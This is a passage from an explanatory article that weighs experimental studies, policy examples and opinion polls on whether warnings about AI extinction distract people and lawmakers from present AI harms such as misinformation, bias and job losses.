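| Capability to cause immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
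| Impact of immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by luck alone.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, but the effect was modest. The rise was 0.28 on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of the scale's range. Worry about immediate harms mostly rose slightly or stayed about the same, and in Study 1 its rise was statistically significant.

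The only result that looks like distraction is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which just missed the 5 percent significance threshold after adjustment. It did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the published figures imply that the true change was probably between −0.2 and +0.4. The difference may come from the sample or the method, since Study 2 included British participants and had each person rate one statement about each kind of outcome, while people in Study 3 rated all the statements.

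The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi write more carefully that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction. Hoes also summarized the results fairly when telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

In every group, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential risk means human extinction. Some may have found extinction too remote to rate on the same scale, or may have been thinking of milder catastrophes.

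### What five headlines can't show

Participants in the experiments read a handful of headlines and answered questions immediately afterwards. In September 2026, people could hear about extinction every day for two weeks, on television and from friends. Repetition might reduce their interest in other harms in a way that a few minutes of reading can't, or it might make them bored with extinction. The experiments took place more than two years before that coverage, and we can't tell from them which of these happened.

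The questionnaire named biased algorithms, misinformation and job losses and asked people to think about each, which may also have undone some of the distraction. A newspaper reader who sees only extinction stories gets no such reminder. Experiments on headlines also wouldn't detect the effect of stories that newsrooms never report. If a newsroom never reports that a hospital's software is misdiagnosing patients, readers can't worry about it.

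Rating scales don't make people choose between risks. A participant can rate both extinction and deepfakes nine out of ten, but a voter who can ask a candidate only one question has to pick a subject. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the earlier studies to rank outcomes and to say whether they would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but they based their main test of the distraction hypothesis on the ratings.

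People in the experiment's catastrophe group read five extinction headlines in a row and nothing else about AI, which is far more one-sided than the coverage most readers see. That favoured the critics, because if extinction stories quickly made people care less about present harms, the effect should have been easy to find.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiment did not test editors' decisions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, concludes that their results are evidence against individuals being distracted from present harms, but do not show what happens to institutions, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms harder to see.

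### Have lawmakers been distracted?

In 2023 an editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, arguing in part that such talk let a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," it concluded. The article *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers this passage.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. According to this argument, it does so because it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, helps companies keep the discussion on the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet.

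They found little evidence that extinction talk causes any of the four. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment boom, and executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have dominated policy debates while playing down risks.

People who doubt that extinction warnings distract lawmakers from present harms find their best example in California in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his objections was that it overlooked smaller, specialised systems that could be just as dangerous. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued after months of extinction warnings, also covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

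Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in this conclusion, but anyone can check what Newsom signed. The examples show that politicians can deal with present harms while others talk about extinction. Extinction talk may still take time away from those harms, since California might have passed a sixth such law if its legislators had not spent months on SB 1047.

Britain's AI safety summit of November 2023 is better evidence for the critics because it focused on extreme dangers. Swoboda and his co-authors reply that international meetings naturally address global problems, much as climate summits discuss warming more than habitat loss. That is reasonable, but the officials who organised the summit still had less time for other work.

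Governments have continued to act on present harms since then. Trump signed the Take It Down Act, on intimate images posted without consent, in May 2025, and by the summer of 2026 the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had moved to restrict data centres. The Hugging Face break-in led to proposals for compulsory security audits, which could protect people from today's hackers as well as from more capable systems later. But Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that some measures against present harms, such as removing bias from training data, may do nothing to prevent extinction, so a regulator with a small budget might have to choose which to address.

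### What people worry about most

Before the September coverage, YouGov, a polling firm, asked Americans how concerned they were about various effects of technology.

| Possible effect of technology | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | 84% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 83% |
| Harm to children's development | 79% |
| Government surveillance | 76% |
| The end of the human race | 41% |

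The question was about technology in general, so some people will have been thinking of social media or nuclear weapons. Still, concern about extinction was about half as common as concern about misinformation or privacy, and in the 27-country count of news articles, privacy was also covered much more than extinction.

Public concern doesn't simply follow AI coverage, though. Only two of the 1,060 harms that Allaham and colleagues sorted by hand were harms to children, but 79 percent of Americans worried about technology's effect on children's development. Parents don't need news coverage to notice how much time their children spend on phones.

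People can also believe in a danger without giving it priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of voters thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

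That leaves about 2 percent who both expected extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in thirteen of those who expected it, compared with about one in seventeen of all voters. Expecting extinction apparently made people only slightly more likely to treat AI as a leading political issue, so before September it can't have taken much attention from anything else. Those who expected it may not have thought voting would help, or may have agreed with the pollster's statement without much thought.

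### Did extinction fears rise after September 2026?

Polls that repeat the same question are the best guide to changes in opinion, but Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The figures below come from YouGov, YouGov (2023) and MarketingProfs, a marketing site that reported the third poll.

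| Date | Adults asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November – 3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |

The extinction statement and the British summit both happened between the first two polls, yet concern did not rise. It was lower again a year later. According to YouGov, it then rose between March and June 2025, well over a year before Coxon resigned.

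By September 2026, liberals were more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending humanity, a split that the national average did not show. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals were concerned, up from 42 percent in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 percent.

Coverage may have contributed to this. ABC and NBC ran alarming reports that month, Fox News mocked them, and Trump called the danger a hoax. But some of the increase among liberals probably came earlier, since concern was already growing in 2025. Many liberals may also have come to distrust AI companies for other reasons, such as data centres or the companies' dealings with the Trump administration.

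Public concern about AI was rising in September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll of 18 to 21 September, found that 53 percent of Democrats, 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed a week of warnings, found that worry was growing in Britain too.

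Between March and June 2025, more Americans became worried about extinction from AI, while fewer expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry. This is one hint that fear of extinction may displace other worries. But slightly more people also became very concerned about particular effects of AI, which does not fit a simple trade-off.

Over a longer period, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 percent in April 2025 to 70 percent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September 2026, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans were still concerned AI might take jobs, and that they wanted to slow its development but not stop it.

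Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The poll can't show that news coverage caused this concern, because there is no earlier result to compare it with. It also isn't comparable with YouGov's results, because YouGov asked about "the end of the human race" and more people are likely to agree with Quinnipiac's milder phrase, a "potential threat to human survival". Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, pointed out that even in this poll Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.
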